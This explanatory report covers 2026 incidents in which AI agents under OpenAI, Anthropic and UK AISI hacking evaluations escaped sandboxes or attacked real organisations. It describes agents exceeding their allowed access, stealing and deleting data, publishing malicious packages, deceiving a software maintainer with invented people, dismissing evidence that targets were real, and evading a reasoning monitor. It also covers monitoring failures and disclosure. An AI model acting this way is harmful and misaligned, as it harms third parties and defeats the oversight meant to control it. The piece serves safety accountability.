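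Unlike MJ Rathbun's deployer, OpenAI had tried to restrict its agents, but they got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Its monitoring was much weaker than its restrictions. OpenAI had systems that read its models' reasoning and looked for dangerous behaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. It had focused them on frontier training runs and on models its own staff were using, which it considered the highest-risk work.

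The agents also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. So in one respect, a hobbyist with a ChatGPT subscription was using a safer agent than OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI improved it after studying what these agents had done.

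### Warnings before and after the attack

OpenAI noticed warning signs three times before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and once more about a week after the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response didn't know about the board |
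| June 27 | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

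The decision on June 27 looks worst. The responders had already worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the shared service as a message board and a way into the network, yet the activity continued for another week until the service crashed. The responders may have thought that the agents could only affect OpenAI's own research systems. Even so, the decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that a laboratory will be careful because it has so much to lose.

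The restart on July 7 is easier to defend, because OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about and removed the shared credentials. The agents still found a new flaw within about a day.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after any of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, by contrast, staff apparently needed a good reason to stop the agents.

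### Anthropic's four break-ins

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. It searched 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A later search found a fourth case, from January 2026, which Muncaster reported in September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

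| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped when it realised the company was real |
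| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

Anthropic had told these models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models therefore didn't have to break out of anything. Neither company had noticed, and neither had the first two victims Anthropic reached, so the attacks might have remained unknown if Anthropic hadn't searched its records.

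In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' behaviour, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that claim in a later assessment. It found that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it wasn't in a simulation, it still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

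Anthropic could fix the problem by closing the bad connection if that were the only cause. But if the models also act recklessly, any test with a gap in its sandbox is dangerous. Newer models seem better but still far from safe. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in April, before anyone knew about the break-ins, the company stopped changing its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But the company admits that these efforts did not cover its tests, especially those run by other companies.

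Some of the human checks at this leading AI laboratory also failed. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but in some cases reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. People there can evidently get used to warnings, much like the surveyed developers who approved agents' actions without looking closely, including many who worked on safety-critical systems.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

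The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has every reason to be careful, but it had a similar incident. In July 2026, it ran 122 tests in which agents had to break into a simulated network. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an action against a real target | Actions |
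|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The overall rate was about 8%, but for Mythos 5 it was 21%. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

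AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, which it describes as "deliberately permissive conditions". It had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and the instructions didn't forbid agents from deceiving people online. By the definition used here, AISI was a permissive deployer with dangerous access. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

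The 8% doesn't apply to ordinary use. A hobbyist's agent normally has its filters on, and few hobbyists ask an agent to break into a network. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so a single bad run can lead to others and raise the count.

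Anthropic's first search gives a far lower rate. Its three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic counted every run in which the model could have got online, whereas AISI gave all its agents internet access. The tests and models also differed, so the two rates aren't really comparable.

Even a rate of one in 23,500 matters to a laboratory. A hobbyist running 10 such tests a day would take more than six years to reach 23,500, while a laboratory that launches tens of thousands of agents for one experiment could do so in a day. The laboratory can therefore be much more careful with each agent than the hobbyist and still have more accidents.

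### Does it matter that these were tests?

Laboratories have a reasonable defence. They ran most of these tests to find out what their models could do before selling them, and a test with every safeguard on wouldn't measure that. If they stopped testing, they would be less careful, and customers might discover the dangerous abilities first.

This justifies switching off a model's filters during a test, but not leaving an unchecked internet connection or running the test unmonitored. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access in a test, and Anthropic wants its partners to confirm that the sandbox is sealed before each test. Both changes keep most of the value of testing.

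The defence also doesn't cover everything. In May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open, and the agent tried to break into the shared package service to get online. In June, an OpenAI model working on a request for public information got into an organisation's internal system and took 147,451 rows of non-public data, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Another model took 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website after the site blocked its request.

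Some incidents were much less serious. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Anthropic had its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Nobody had asked the model to hack anything, but it was allowed to submit forms to strangers. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, claiming it might have information about an unsolved murder, and the site marked the message as spam.

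### Disclosure and pauses

Laboratories also point out that they published what went wrong. Anthropic deserves a fair amount of credit for this, since it found and reported break-ins that the first two victims it reached hadn't noticed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for others and found none as serious. OpenAI published a detailed report, but it would have found it difficult to keep quiet, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted its part.

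OpenAI's disclosures have often come late. Financiarul, citing Fortune, counted 19 incidents on the company's public list in October, most of which had happened in May or June. OpenAI had discovered three of the four newest entries only in August or September.

The list may also be far from complete. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI privately told dozens of organisations about intrusions, most of which never became public (Inc. Russia, 2026). These are allegations, and the state may count incidents differently from OpenAI. The company denies systematically neglecting safety and says that all major developers face the same risks.

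The pauses are better evidence of care, because they slowed the laboratories down in a very competitive business. OpenAI stopped using the model mainly responsible for the attack. It also paused part of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*) and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. In September, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns about unauthorised behaviour.

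Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of a problem, and later paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. AISI ended its tests within an hour of the first alert. By comparison, MJ Rathbun's deployer kept the agent running for six days after learning about the complaints. Few hobbyists have a security team to alert them to problems, and nobody can make them stop.

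But pausing after an accident doesn't undo it, and the laboratories resumed much of this work within weeks, after adding safeguards. Anthropic, for example, built a system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape and alerts a person. Anthropic says the system reliably catches the behaviour behind its earlier incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claims about being in a simulation as true.

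Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Anthropic has agreed to let METR interview its staff and examine transcripts for at least eight weeks. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI is starting a trial in which METR and three other organisations can study its internal models and monitoring systems. OpenAI can still withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, so these organisations may not see everything.

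### Why laboratories dominate the record

Public reports describe a much larger number of serious incidents at laboratories than among hobbyists. This doesn't mean that laboratories are less careful, because they keep records of what their agents do, pay people to search those records, and sometimes publish the results. A hobbyist whose agent broke into a stranger's server might never find out, and could easily delete the evidence if they did.

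Suppose laboratories and hobbyists each caused 100 break-ins in a year. If laboratories found and disclosed half of theirs, while hobbyists disclosed 2%, the public would hear about 50 from laboratories and two from hobbyists. The 25-to-one ratio would come entirely from disclosure. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real rates for either group.

The same bias makes laboratories hard to compare, because one that searches 481 million transcripts will probably look worse than one that searches none. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That number doesn't show how many caused harm,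 but it suggests that the published cases are a small selection.

Even independent investigators have to consider whether a company will invite them back. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI decided which dates METR would examine and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says it stands by its conclusions, but admits that in judgement calls about drafting and redactions it considered the risk of discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents.

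METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. If every laboratory had to do this, none would look reckless merely because it had searched more thoroughly than its competitors. The record would still omit hobbyists and most of the companies whose employees run OpenClaw without telling anyone.
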